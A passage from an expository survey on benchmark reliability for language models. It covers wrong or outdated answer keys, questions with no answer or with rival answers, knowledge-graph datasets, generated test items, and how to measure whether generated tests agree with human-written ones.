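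Test results can also reveal a false source. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) look at which models answer each question correctly. Models with high total scores should usually do better on any given question, so success on the question should correlate positively with total score. If the Louisbourg key were 1756, the strongest models would answer 1757 and lose the point, while weaker models would sometimes gain it by guessing. The correlation could then turn negative.

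Truong and colleagues used this and two related measures to choose questions for experts to review in nine benchmarks. In the best case, 84% of the flagged questions had a real fault. Removing faulty questions can also change a model's ranking. On the revised version of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place. But the method requires results from many models, and it will miss a false key when the strongest models give the same wrong answer.

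Confirming that a reference answer is true takes someone who can look beyond the source. The people who labelled responses for Valjakka and colleagues started with the reference answer and consulted outside sources when it did not settle a claim. Two of them labelled the same 300 responses and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Checking takes much longer in difficult subjects. The experts who re-examined suspicious questions for *SuperGPQA* spent more than half an hour on each one, which would come to over 500 hours for a test of 1,000 questions.

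## Questions with no answer or more than one

A benchmark item can be unusable even if its reference answer is true and follows from the source. The question may not make clear what it refers to, or it may have another answer that is just as correct.

### What the tested model has to work with

A question is answerable if it has a definite answer that the tested model can find with the materials it has. Depending on the test, the model may get the source passage, search a collection of documents, or have only the question and its memory. The same question can therefore be answerable in one test but not in another.

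SQuAD's question "What day was the game played on?" has a clear answer, 7 February 2016, when it is read with its paragraph about Super Bowl 50, the championship game of the 2015 American football season. A model that isn't given the paragraph can't tell which game the question refers to, even if it knows the date of every Super Bowl.

A question that its source passage doesn't answer may still have a well-known answer. *Know What You Don't Know* includes a passage about researchers who concluded in 2011 that a variant of *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death. The right response to the question "Who discovered Y. pestis?" is that the passage doesn't contain the answer, even though it is well known that Alexandre Yersin identified the bacterium in 1894.

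| Question | With its passage | With a search of Wikipedia | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What day was the game played on? | Answerable | Not answerable | Not answerable |
| On what date did Super Bowl 50 take place? | Answerable | Answerable | Answerable if the model remembers |
| Who discovered *Y. pestis*? | Not answerable | Answerable | Answerable if the model remembers |
| How many days does a certain company's private manual allow for refunds? | Answerable | Not answerable | Not answerable |

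The refund question is clear once it names the company, but only someone with the manual can answer it. A test from memory therefore needs self-contained questions about things the tested model could have learned.

Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, measured how much a model's accuracy depends on its access to documents. They adapted questions from four existing tests to a fixed collection of 553 million documents. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 79% of the 423 questions correctly from memory and 92% when it could search the collection. They then gave the model the supporting documents for the 34 questions it had missed with search, and it answered 32 of them correctly. Qwen 3.5 9B, a much smaller model, answered 23% correctly from memory and 53% with search. A model's failure to answer a question from memory is therefore weak evidence that the question is faulty.

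A document collection can also contain the answer to a question without confirming every clue in it. One long question asks who wrote a letter discussed in a magazine article, and identifies the magazine by an article it had published 24 or 25 years earlier. The answer is Edward Winslow, a passenger on the *Mayflower*. The documents covered Winslow's letter, but none named the magazine or dated the earlier article. A model could answer "Winslow" from the letter alone, without confirming several of the clues.

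Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues require evidence for every clue, so they kept only 80 of the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus, one of the four tests. Some of the other 750 may also be answerable from the collection, because the researchers used a fairly simple keyword search that can miss evidence.

Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S³-R1*, use a check that takes less compute on questions they generate for training. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers each question once from the documents used to generate it and once from 40 documents returned by a keyword search. They keep the question if the two answers share enough words. This should catch "What day was the game played on?", because the search would return documents about many different games. The check can't establish that a question has only one correct answer, because the two answers may agree even when a document the search missed contains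 a different correct one.

### Rewriting a question so that it stands alone

YourExpertBench+ removes questions that contain phrases such as "according to the passage", which are easy to find. But searching for phrases discards some good questions and misses many bad ones. Majurski and Matuszek approved a physics question about why lifting with the legs reduces the force on the spine "as illustrated in the example", which a tested model can answer without seeing the example. "What day was the game played on?" contains no such phrase, but it can't be answered without a passage that identifies the game.

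A model can often repair such questions. Majurski and Matuszek had Meta's Llama-4-Maverick rewrite the Super Bowl question to ask on "which specific date" Super Bowl 50 took place, and the model added the stadium, city and state to the question. It also supplied three wrong dates as options (7 January, 14 January and 14 February) and kept 7 February 2016 as the correct answer.

Details the model adds can change which answers are correct. The paragraph also mentions that the Denver Broncos won the game, so the model could have written "On what date did the Denver Broncos win the Super Bowl?" That question sounds natural and the key is still correct, but the paragraph calls this the team's third title, so two other dates are also correct.

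Added details can also give the answer away. If the rewritten question had placed the game "in February 2016", both January options would be ruled out and a guess would be right half the time. Naming Levi's Stadium would give away the answer to a question about where the game took place, though it is harmless in a question about the date. Even there, it could reveal the answer to the location question if a tested model receives the whole test in a single prompt.

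Majurski and Matuszek checked that the rewriting had not changed the questions too much by using a judging model and by comparing the embeddings of the old and new versions. The embedding comparison is a poor guide here because changing a name or number hardly affects it, and because adding missing context is supposed to make the two versions differ.

Extra detail may make questions easier even when it doesn't reveal the answer. In the same study, models tended to score higher on generated tests with longer questions, relative to their scores on the human-written tests. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the detail helps a model recall the right information. The trend is rough, and the models that wrote the longest questions may have written easier ones for other reasons. Still, "Super Bowl 50" is enough to identify the game, so naming the stadium could give a hint without making the question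 any clearer.

### Why a passage can't rule out other answers

A passage can show that an answer fits the question, but it usually can't rule out other correct answers, because those may be found outside the passage.

Suppose the question is "Which fort did the French capture from the British in 1756?" and the key is Oswego. The Louisbourg paragraph supports this key, but Fort St Philip on Minorca, in the Mediterranean, also surrendered to the French that year. Adding "in North America" excludes Fort St Philip but not Fort Bull, in what is now New York State, which a French force took in March 1756. A tested model that answers "Fort Bull" would be marked wrong despite being correct, and nothing in the paragraph would alert the question writer to the problem.

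Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research*, put the requirement in mathematical form. If a question imposes constraints c₁ to cₙ, and S(cᵢ) is the set of things that satisfy constraint cᵢ, then the set of correct answers is:

A = S(c₁) ∩ S(c₂) ∩ … ∩ S(cₙ), and a question with a unique answer has |A| = 1

To confirm that Oswego belongs to A, a checker needs one fact about Oswego for each constraint. To confirm that A has no other members, the checker needs to know, for every other fort, at least one constraint it fails.

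For some questions, the writer can tell whether there is more than one correct answer. Super Bowl 50 took place on one date, so a question asking for that date has only one answer. In a multiple-choice question, the writer has to rule out only the other options. A source may also give a complete list of answers, or the test maker may have a database that can return every match.

A question can also have two correct answers because it can be read in two ways. "In what year did Louisbourg fall?" could mean the siege of 1745 or the one in 1758. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates questions like this, whose readings have incompatible answers, from open questions, which have one reading and any number of compatible answers. Naming the siege fixes the Louisbourg question, but an open question needs a different way of grading.

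A mathematics item from the textbook audit is a good example of an open question. It asks for an equation whose only apparent solution makes a denominator zero. The answer key gives (x − 1)/(x − 1) = 2, which leads to the forbidden value x = 1, but (x − 5)/(x − 5) = 2 works just as well, and so do infinitely many other equations. The question is clear, and a grader could mark it fairly by checking whether the tested model's equation has the required property, but not by comparing it with the key.

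When a question has a limited number of answers, the key can list them all. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) does this for 3,600 questions generated from Wikipedia, which average about nine or ten answers each. People judged about 91% of the answers correct. The list also has to be complete, so the test maker again has to rule out every other answer.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues check unusually carefully for rival answers. An auditing model looks for them and must find evidence that each one fails a constraint. Failing to find evidence that Fort Bull fell to the French, for example, would not be enough to rule it out. A second model then looks for more rivals, a third checks the evidence, and one of the researchers makes the decision. In the questions that ask for sets or totals, about 35% of the reasoning steps serve only to exclude candidates.

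The researchers narrowed the wording of 92 of the 423 questions. They acknowledge that the search may still have missed a rival answer, because ruling that out would require reading all 553 million documents.

*A²Search* (2025) roughly estimates how often questions in existing tests have a valid answer other than the key. It collected answers from five models with search and used an automatic check to decide whether any alternative had enough supporting evidence. The share of questions with a valid alternative ranged from 7.0% in TriviaQA to 19.7% in MuSiQue, with HotpotQA at 11.1%. People wrote the questions in TriviaQA and HotpotQA, so the problem is not limited to generated tests. The estimates could be too high if the check accepted weak evidence, or too low because they include only alternatives that at least one of the five models gave.

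### Working backwards from the answer

Many questions for search agents, models that look things up over many steps, start from the answer. The question writer picks a person or thing and adds constraints until, ideally, nothing else satisfies them all. Xia and colleagues built a system called InfoSeek on this principle. A planning model decides what to do next, and a browsing model reads the pages. With Alan Turing as the answer, the process could go like this:

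1. The browsing model picks Turing's Wikipedia page and connects it to a related page, such as Princeton University's.
2. It takes facts from Turing's page that should together identify him, such as his birth in London, his Cambridge degree and his Princeton PhD in 1938.
3. To add depth, it follows links to further pages and describes what it finds there instead of naming it. The question might then give facts about Princeton, so that the tested model has to identify the university first.
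4. When the question is complex enough and every hidden name has enough clues, the planning model puts it into words.

The process cost about $570 for 52,138 questions, or roughly one cent each.

Each added constraint either reduces the number of possible answers or leaves it unchanged, but it is hard to know when only one answer remains. Turing's page shows that he meets all three conditions, but it doesn't list everyone else who received a Princeton PhD in 1938. Someone could check that finite list, though InfoSeek has no step for this.

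Xia and colleagues' system checks for uniqueness by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the pages behind the question, mixed with unrelated documents. The system drops the question if the model gets it wrong, finds several possible answers or can't solve it. The check can find a second correct answer only if one of the pages or documents provided happens to describe it. Their quality checks don't include a human count of questions with a second correct answer.

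In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three annotators look for plausible alternative answers to search questions from their own system. Among 50 questions that the system had accepted without changes, 94% had a single answer. With so few questions, the true share with more than one answer could be between about 2% and 16%. Annotators can also miss obscure alternatives.

They also examined 50 questions that a solving model had at first failed to answer and the system had then repaired. Only 72% had a single answer before the repairs, and 90% did afterwards. Many of the drafts were too vague. The system makes questions harder by making their clues less specific, for example by changing 1863 to "the second half of the nineteenth century", and less specific clues fit more candidates. In one draft, "a certain European capital" and similar phrases also fitted an unrelated person.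 The repaired version specifies the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe.

### Beam's filters

The AI company Reflection AI used a modified InfoSeek to make training tasks for its open-weight model Beam, as Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. It kept up to 20,000 tokens of each article instead of 1,000, required the answer to have a Wikipedia page of more than 200 words, and retried questions that failed validation. It also put the questions through a longer series of filters:

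| Filter | What it removed |
|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Questions whose own text revealed the answer |
| Memorisation | Questions that a model could answer without searching |
| Solvability | Questions that relied on pages the search tool could not reach |
| Wrong or rival answers | Questions where a judging model rejected the key, preferred a common alternative, or found that both or neither fitted |
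| Unreliable grading | Questions on which the judge was inconsistent or too subjective |
| Language | Questions mainly in a language other than English |
| Difficulty | Questions on which a strong model did not beat a weak one by at least 12.5 percentage points, unless the weak one always failed |
| Validity | Questions that another model found invalid when it compared them with the facts collected for them |
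| Grounding | Questions whose answer another model found unsupported by the source pages |

The filter for rival answers is the most direct check that a question has only one answer. A model attempts each question several times. If it repeatedly gives an answer other than the reference answer, and both satisfy the question, the filter removes the question. This is a better test than mixing in unrelated documents because it looks for answers that tested models are likely to give, but it can't find a rival answer that no model produces.

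Reflection AI found the InfoSeek tasks useful earlier in Beam's development but "largely too easy" by the end of its training. Deng and colleagues also found the original InfoSeek questions easy for a model that could search, with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B answering 97.5% of a sample of 200. Xia and colleagues had reported that an older Qwen model failed more than 90% of the questions, but it had to answer from memory.

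The 97.5% score is also indirect evidence that few of the questions have a second answer that is easy to find. If many did, a model with search would have given those answers more often and been marked wrong. But InfoSeek's questions and answers had been public for months before this Qwen model came out, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

Adding constraints to secure a unique answer can make a question easier, because a single revealing clue may be enough to solve it. If a question about Turing mentions that he worked on breaking the Enigma code, a model can ignore the clues about London, Cambridge and Princeton. Deng and colleagues therefore prefer clues that are weak individually but identify the answer together. Such questions are harder to solve by a shortcut, but it is also harder to be sure that only one answer fits.

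### Questions with no answer on purpose

Some questions are unanswerable by accident, like the Alpaca request to summarise an article that the model couldn't open. Test makers also write unanswerable questions on purpose, to see whether a model declines instead of guessing. The reference answer for these is "no answer", and a model earns the point by declining.

SQuAD 2.0 contains 53,775 questions written to be unanswerable. Crowdworkers had to make each question relevant to its paragraph, which also had to contain a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is the tempting answer to "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" When people or models wrongly answered unanswerable questions, about half of their answers exactly matched the tempting one.

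To check the labels, the researchers inspected 100 of these questions and found that 93 had no answer in the paragraph. The other seven were mislabelled, so a model that answered them correctly would be marked wrong, as it would be with a wrong key. The researchers also had other crowdworkers answer every question in the development and test sets, with about five people per question.

Automatic methods of the time produced easier unanswerable questions than crowdworkers did. *Know What You Don't Know* compared the crowdworkers' questions with ones made by swapping words according to fixed rules, or by pairing a question with a different paragraph. The best model scored at least 15 points higher on the automatic questions. Today's language models can write much subtler questions than those rules could, so this result is no longer a good reason to avoid generating unanswerable questions automatically.

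A model given the Louisbourg paragraph might write "In what year did French naval deployments defend Fort Oswego?" The French captured Oswego and never defended it with a fleet, so the question has no answer, though 1757 may look like one. The model might also ask who commanded the French ships at Louisbourg in 1757, which the paragraph doesn't mention. A checker can confirm within a minute that the paragraph answers neither question.

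The question about Oswego rests on a false premise, so it has no answer in any setting. The paragraph doesn't name the commander, but any good history of the campaign names him as the Comte Dubois de La Motte. If a test maker moves the question about him from a reading test to a test with search, "no answer" is no longer the correct key.

Declining to answer matters most in systems that answer from a company's or a court's documents. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) studied such a system with DragonBall, a set of questions about finance, law and medicine. The reference answer to some of them is "Unable to answer". One of these questions is which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on. The system answered the New York Stock Exchange, apparently because it had retrieved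 irrelevant passages that mentioned New York. When asked for another company's liabilities at the end of 2019, it added and subtracted unrelated sums and answered $85 million.

An "Unable to answer" key is much harder to check for a whole collection than for a paragraph, because it is correct only if no document contains the answer. A search may find nothing because its wording is wrong. For instance, the document with the answer might refer to Retail Emporium only as "the company". The search for rival answers in *CMASS* suggests a better check, in which a separate model tries to find an answer using several wordings, and the question is removed if it finds one. If the collection is small, a person or model can read all of it.

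A test also needs a sensible mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. About half of the questions in SQuAD's newer test set have no answer, so a program that always declined to answer would have scored 48.9 out of 100, less than 18 points below the best of the three models in the original study. Reporting separate scores for the two kinds of question would expose such a program.

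## Using records and computed results as the source

A database is more useful than a passage for checking that a question has only one answer, because a program can search all the records and return every match. A passage can show that an answer fits, but rarely that no other answer does. Many tests draw on a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object. In ⟨Fort Oswego, captured by, France⟩, for example, the predicate is "captured by". Triples that mention the same thing are linked, so the database forms a network. Two large knowledge graphs are Wikidata, which volunteers edit, and Freebase, which has had no updates since 2016.

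### From records to a question

Programmers search a knowledge graph by writing a query, usually in the language SPARQL. *CBench* (Orogat, Liu and El-Roby, 2021) describes the core of a query as a set of triples with variables in place of some parts. The database returns everything that matches them.

Suppose a small graph has these records:

| Fort | Captured by | Year of capture |
|---|---|---|
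| Fort Bull | France | 1756 |
| Fort Oswego | France | 1756 |
| Fort St Philip | France | 1756 |
| Fort William Henry | France | 1757 |

Each row combines two triples, such as ⟨Fort Bull, captured by, France⟩ and ⟨Fort Bull, year of capture, 1756⟩. A query for every x that satisfies both ⟨x, captured by, France⟩ and ⟨x, year of capture, 1756⟩ returns Fort Bull, Fort Oswego and Fort St Philip. A template or a language model then turns the query into the question "Which forts did the French capture in 1756?", and the three names become the reference answer.

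The Louisbourg paragraph mentions only one of these three forts, so the graph gives a more complete key. But the key omits any answer that is missing from the graph. If the record for Fort Bull were missing, a tested model that named all three forts would lose the point. An example from Orogat and colleagues has the same weakness. The question asks for companies that have more than a million employees or started in Beijing. The key, which comes from a small part of the DBpedia graph, lists only Lenovo and Indian Railways, but Walmart and Baidu also qualify.

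The question's wording also has to match the query. A language model might write "Which forts did the French capture in North America in 1756?" because it sounds more natural. The records are still correct and the query still returns three forts, but one of them, Fort St Philip, is on Minorca and no longer belongs in the answer key.

### An audit of 16 datasets

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, manually checked more than 1,000 question–answer pairs from 16 knowledge-graph datasets. Two annotators reviewed each pair and settled disagreements by discussion. Only 52% of the 100 pairs from WebQSP and 49.33% of the 300 from CWQ were correct. These are the two most widely used datasets of this kind, and about 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 tested systems on one or both.

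The average across all datasets was 57%. For most of them, the annotators checked only 60 pairs, so a typical rate could be off by about 12 points in either direction. The table groups the datasets by how their makers produced the questions and combines the two versions of LC-QuAD.

| How the questions were made | Share of pairs that were correct |
|---|---|
| People wrote or collected them | FreeBaseQA 99%, CSQA 65%, ComplexQuestions 63%, QALD-9-Plus 63%, QALD-9 62%, WebQSP 52%, SimpleDBpediaQA 43% |
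| A program worked from the graph, and templates or people supplied the wording | CFQ 72%, GraphQuestions 70%, KQA Pro 67%, CWQ 49%, LC-QuAD 38%, GrailQA 30%, MetaQA 20% |
| A language model wrote them | Dynamic-KGQA 45% |

Only one of the 16 datasets used a language model to write its questions, so the audit is weak evidence of how well models do this. It is better evidence that a structured source doesn't guarantee good items, whoever writes them. FreeBaseQA did so well partly because its questions are simple trivia that people had already written and other people then checked. GPT-4o answered 90% of them without access to the graph.

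### Where the errors came from

Some reference answers don't answer the question asked. A question in WebQSP asks where Andy Murray started playing tennis, and its reference answer is 2005. He turned professional that year, so the underlying record may be accurate. In QALD-9-Plus, the reference answer to a question about whom Bill Clinton's daughter married is Chelsea Clinton, the daughter herself. A checker who only confirmed that the answer was in the knowledge graph would miss both errors.

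Other answer keys are incomplete. GraphQuestions includes a question about which animals support the British coat of arms, but its key lists only the lion and omits the unicorn. GrailQA includes a question about which fossil is from the Eocene, an epoch that lasted more than 20 million years, and its key lists only *Darwinius masillae*.

Bad wording can make a question impossible to answer. One CWQ question asks which author wrote editions of "Notes from My Travels 's husband", and the reference answer is Brad Pitt. Angelina Jolie wrote *Notes from My Travels*, so a program had apparently replaced her name with the title of her book. Ambiguous questions are easier to overlook. One WebQSP question asks what George Wilson does for a living, but several athletes have that name, as do characters in *The Great Gatsby* and *Dennis the Menace*. Another asks for "the book" by Charles Darwin, and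 its answer key has 153 entries, only 94 of them distinct.

Some reference answers were once correct but are now out of date. WebQSP lists Ollanta Humala as the president of Peru "now", but he left office in 2016. FreeBaseQA lists Karl Lagerfeld, who died in 2019, as Chanel's current creative director.

The paper gives examples of these causes but doesn't count how often each occurs. The 52% figure for WebQSP therefore doesn't distinguish between reference answers that were wrong from the start and those that were right in 2016 but wrong by 2025. The annotators also made a mistake when they rejected a GrailQA question partly because they thought 12.75 hours ahead of UTC was not a standard time zone. New Zealand's Chatham Islands use that time zone, although the question was still too garbled to use.

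A second audit suggests that ambiguity can be a bigger problem than wrong answer keys. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) had two people review 690 items from four datasets. The questions in PopQA and EntityQuestions are templates filled with names from Wikidata, while people wrote the questions in TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The share of usable items was 43% for PopQA, 78% for EntityQuestions, 73% for TriviaQA and 84% for NQ-Open.

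These rates aren't comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, because a usable item also needed good paraphrases and plausible wrong answers, and an earlier filter had removed many unstable or ambiguous questions. The agreement statistics imply that the reviewers doubted only about five of the 690 answer keys, but for 23% of the items they disagreed about whether the question had a single clear answer. A template can easily produce such questions if it inserts a name without identifying which person or film it refers to.

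### Keeping keys up to date

If a dataset stores a query with each question, rerunning the queries updates its answer keys. Orogat and colleagues' program CBench, which combines 17 datasets, does this before it tests a system. It runs the stored queries on the graph that the system will use.

This works only if someone maintains the graph. WebQSP and CWQ draw on Freebase, which is no longer maintained, so rerunning their queries would return Humala again. The questions can be moved to another graph, but the two graphs may define things differently. SimpleDBpediaQA, which moved questions from Freebase to DBpedia, had to handle relations that run in opposite directions in the two graphs. Only 43% of its pairs passed the audit.

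Updating the reference answers also changes the test. A model that scored a point in March for naming Peru's president may lose it in September with the same answer. Adding a date to the question, as with the Nebraska minimum wage, avoids this.

### KGQAGen

Zhang and colleagues also built KGQAGen, a question generator that uses the graph to write and check questions. It starts with a topic from Wikipedia's list of vital articles, such as the Nobel Prize, and retrieves about 15 connected triples from Wikidata. GPT-4.1 assesses whether they are enough for a question that needs at least two linked facts. If not, it lists the entities worth exploring, and a program adds 10 to 15 triples for each. When there are enough, GPT-4.1 writes the question, the reference answer, a list of the supporting triples and a SPARQL query.

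The prompt includes an example with these two triples:

- ⟨Johann Martin Schleyer, nominated for, Nobel Peace Prize⟩
- ⟨International Volapük Academy, founded by, Johann Martin Schleyer⟩

One example question is "Which Nobel Peace Prize nominee also founded the International Volapük Academy?" The reference answer is Schleyer. The question combines two facts, but a tested model only needs to know who founded the academy to answer it, so counting facts can overstate how much reasoning a question requires.

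A program then runs the query on Wikidata and keeps the item if the result matches the key exactly. If it doesn't, GPT-4o mini gets up to three attempts to revise the query, and the program discards the item if none of them works. The program kept 10,787 of 15,451 items.

This is a better check than asking a model to reread the supporting triples. GPT-4.1 saw only a sample of the graph, so it may have missed other correct answers. The query searches all of Wikidata, so it should return those answers and reveal a mismatch with the key. But a revised query passes as soon as its result matches the key, so a revision could hide the problem by adding a condition that isn't in the question. Having another model write a query from the question alone would be a stricter test.

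Zhang and colleagues manually checked 300 random items using the same procedure as in their audit and found that 289 (96.3%) were correct. The true error rate is probably between about 2% and 6.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54% to 85% when it received the supporting triples, which suggests that most reference answers follow from them.

The comparison with the 57% average for older datasets slightly favors Zhang and colleagues' dataset, because they checked its items soon after making them, when few records had had time to go out of date. They acknowledge that mistakes and gaps in Wikidata can still affect the questions.

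### Calculating an answer from records

Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026), in *DRBENCHER*, generate questions for AI agents that have to look things up and then do a calculation. One of their examples is about Mount Fuji. The system works in this order:

1. It finds an entity with numerical properties in Wikidata, such as the mountain's height.
2. It picks a formula that fits those properties, such as one for air pressure at the summit, and runs code to compute the key.
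3. It follows links of up to two steps through the graph, and gpt-oss-120b turns what it finds into clues about the mountain. At least three clues have to agree with both the graph and Wikipedia.
4. The same model writes a question that describes the mountain without naming it and asks for the pressure.

To answer, an agent has to identify the mountain from the clues, find its height and apply the formula. The pressure is:

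P = P₀e^(−Mgh/RT)

Here P₀ is the pressure at sea level, M is the molar mass of air, g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is the height, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. For a height of 3,776 metres and a temperature of 15 °C, the formula gives about 64.8 kilopascals.

Computing the answer with code avoids a language model's arithmetic errors, but the question still has to state the assumptions. At 0 °C the same formula gives 63.2 kilopascals, which is 2.4% lower. Lee and colleagues accept answers within 2% of the key, so if a question left out the temperature, a tested model that reasonably assumed 0 °C could be marked wrong.

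Human reviewers found 268 of 354 questions valid (76%). The other 86 had these faults:

| Fault | Questions | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or incorrect record | 30 | Company accounts, for example, had changed since the system collected them |
| Ambiguous description | 24 | The clues did not clearly identify one entity |
| Invented or exaggerated clue | 19 | A compound "found in" a species became one "produced by" it |
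| Wrong entity | 9 | The clues did not match the entity behind the key |
| Fact attached to the wrong thing | 4 | A question said that the Nufenen Pass borders the Uri Alps, but it is the surrounding range that does |

Bad records caused about a third of the faults. Most of the rest arose when a language model turned correct records into words, and the review lists no arithmetic errors. Financial questions had 22 of the 30 bad records, because company figures change every quarter. Lee and colleagues also report an 84% validity rate that doesn't count bad records as errors. This is a fair measure of the writing, but a tested model loses credit whether the fault is in the writing or the record.

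The 76% is uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed. On the 159 questions that two people reviewed, they gave the same verdict 76% of the time, while chance alone would produce about 66% agreement. Most disagreements were about whether a clue was exaggerated or ambiguous. One of the researchers made the final decision in every case.

### What 89 matching keys prove

After writing the questions, Lee and colleagues remove the easy ones. They have gpt-oss-120b attempt each question ten times from memory and ten times with a browser and other tools. They discard a question if the model answers it correctly in at least five of the ten attempts in either round.

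Like BenchMaker's search for hard questions, this filter may favour questions with wrong reference answers. For example, a model with a browser will appear to fail if it finds a company's revised revenue figure but the reference answer is still the old one.

The same model wrote the questions and judged their difficulty, so Lee and colleagues repeated the filtering with Llama 4 Maverick. The original filter had kept 113 questions and the new one kept 193, and 89 questions were in both sets. The answer keys for all 89 were identical. Lee and colleagues take this as confirmation that whether the answers are correct doesn't depend on the filter model.

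The keys had to match because the system computed them before either filter ran, and both filters received the same questions and could only keep or discard them. If the record for a mountain's height were wrong, both sets would contain the same wrong key, so the match doesn't show that the keys are correct. Recomputing them from an independent database would test that. The comparison does show that the choice of filter model has a large effect on which questions are kept, since Llama kept 104 that gpt-oss-120b had rejected as too easy.

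### Inventing the facts first

Real records can be wrong, incomplete or out of date. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids this with RIKER, a system that first fills a database with made-up people, companies and properties and the relations between them. Templates then turn the records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, with some variation in tone and layout. The questions come from the same database, and a query supplies each reference answer.

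Suppose the database has three leases from one landlord, at $1,200, $1,500 and $1,800 a month, and the third ended in June. A query for the landlord's total monthly rent in July adds the first two and returns $2,700. The tested model gets only the documents, so it has to find the leases, exclude the one that ended and add the other two rents.

The documents also have to agree with each other. If a program generated each one separately, the same employee might have different managers in two evaluations, and a question about the manager would have two right answers. RIKER draws names and relations from a shared pool, so a sales agent in a lease can also appear in a sales report and a staff evaluation without contradictions.

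The database contains every fact in this invented world, so a test maker can also use it to tell which questions have no answer. RIKER includes questions about people whose names it leaves out of every document, and the only correct response is that the answer is unknown. With real documents, a test maker would have to search the whole collection to be sure that a question had no answer. Most answers are single names, numbers or lists, so a program can grade them without a judging model.

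The test maker can also replace the whole test if it leaks. Roig generated four sets of documents with the same settings and tested four models on each. Accuracy varied across the sets by 1.5 points for the two best models and by 6.1 for the weakest. The two best swapped places between sets, but they were nearly tied. This is good evidence that one version of the test can replace another, though all four versions use the same templates and would share any bias the templates introduce.

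Even with a reliable answer key, a small number of questions can give a misleading result. In the set with the shortest total length, Qwen3-Next-80B invented answers to 41% of the questions that had no answer. There were only about 11 such questions, which Roig suspects is why the rate was so high. In a larger follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) reports a rate of 7% for the same model at the same length, using its best settings.

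The wording of a question can still make it ambiguous. One of RIKER's sample questions is how many leases were active in the third quarter of 2024. A lease that ended in August was active for part of the quarter, and the query that computes the answer has to include or exclude it. If the question doesn't say whether such leases count, a tested model can read every document correctly and still give a different number from the reference answer.

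The drawback of this control is that the test doesn't measure what a model knows about the real world. The documents are also tidier than real ones. An actual lease may have handwritten changes, or a later amendment that contradicts an earlier clause, and templates include such complications only if someone thinks to add them. Roig therefore claims only that a system that can't find facts in these documents will also fail on real ones, not that one that succeeds will do well in practice. Even this claim needs testing, since a model could struggle with some quirk of the templates that real documents don't have. A company could test it by having people write and check a smaller set of questions about its own leases.

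### Comparing the four kinds of source

Computed keys vary in reliability. AutoBencher computes the keys to its mathematics questions with Python code, and when a question contains all the numbers it needs, errors in outside records can't affect the key. DRBencher's code uses figures from a database, so a correct program can still produce a wrong key if those figures are wrong. The table shows how well each kind of source ensures the four properties of a usable item.

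| Source | Supported key | True key | Self-contained question | Single right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | A checker can compare the key with the text | Only if the passage is true | No, the question may rely on the passage | Rarely, because other answers may be outside the passage |
| Record | Yes, if the query matches the question | Only if the record is correct and up to date | No, a name alone may be ambiguous | Among the records, if the query returns one result, but missing records can hide others |
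| Computed result | Yes, anyone can rerun the code | Only if the inputs and formula are right | No, the question has to state the inputs or identify where to find them | Yes, if the question fixes the method, units and rounding |
| Invented world | Yes, if the documents match the database | Yes, within the invented world | No, the tested model needs the documents | Yes, if the question has only one reading |

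## Whether generated tests agree with human-written ones

Models may score or rank differently on a generated test than on a human-written one, even if every generated item is sound. Researchers check this by giving the same models both tests and comparing the results.

### Two measures of agreement

Suppose n models take both tests. Let x be a model's score on the human-written test, y its score on the generated one, and x̄ and ȳ the averages over all the models. The score correlation, or Pearson's r, is:

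r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

It is 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and close to 0 when they have no linear relationship. The rank correlation, or Spearman's ρ, uses only the order of the models. If d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests and no models tie, then:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A high correlation between the two tests doesn't mean that a score on one can replace a score on the other. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on the human-written test and 60%, 50% and 40% on the generated one, Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ are both 1, although every model scores 30 points lower on the generated test. If the generated scores are instead 60%, 59% and 20%, ρ is still 1 but r falls to 0.88.

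Both measures also depend heavily on which models take the tests. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same ability with 200 different questions each. For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, the luck of which questions appear moves its score by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. If V is the variance of the models' true accuracies, the expected correlation between the tests is roughly:

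r ≈ V / (V + 3.2²)

The formula gives 0.96 for models whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, but only 0.28 when the standard deviation is 2 points. It slightly underestimates agreement for closely matched models, because a batch of hard questions lowers all their scores together without changing their order. Still, the same two tests can agree well or poorly depending on how widely the models' accuracies vary.

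Models of very different strength are easy to rank, even with a test that has no questions. *Uncheatable Eval* measures how well models compress text, which depends on how well they predict it. Across 80 models, its results for scientific papers and code had a rank correlation of −0.88 with accuracy on MMLU, negative because a lower compression rate is better. *SimBench* (2025) tests how well models simulate human behaviour, and its scores have a correlation of 0.94 with those on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These are different skills, but strong models tend to be better at both.

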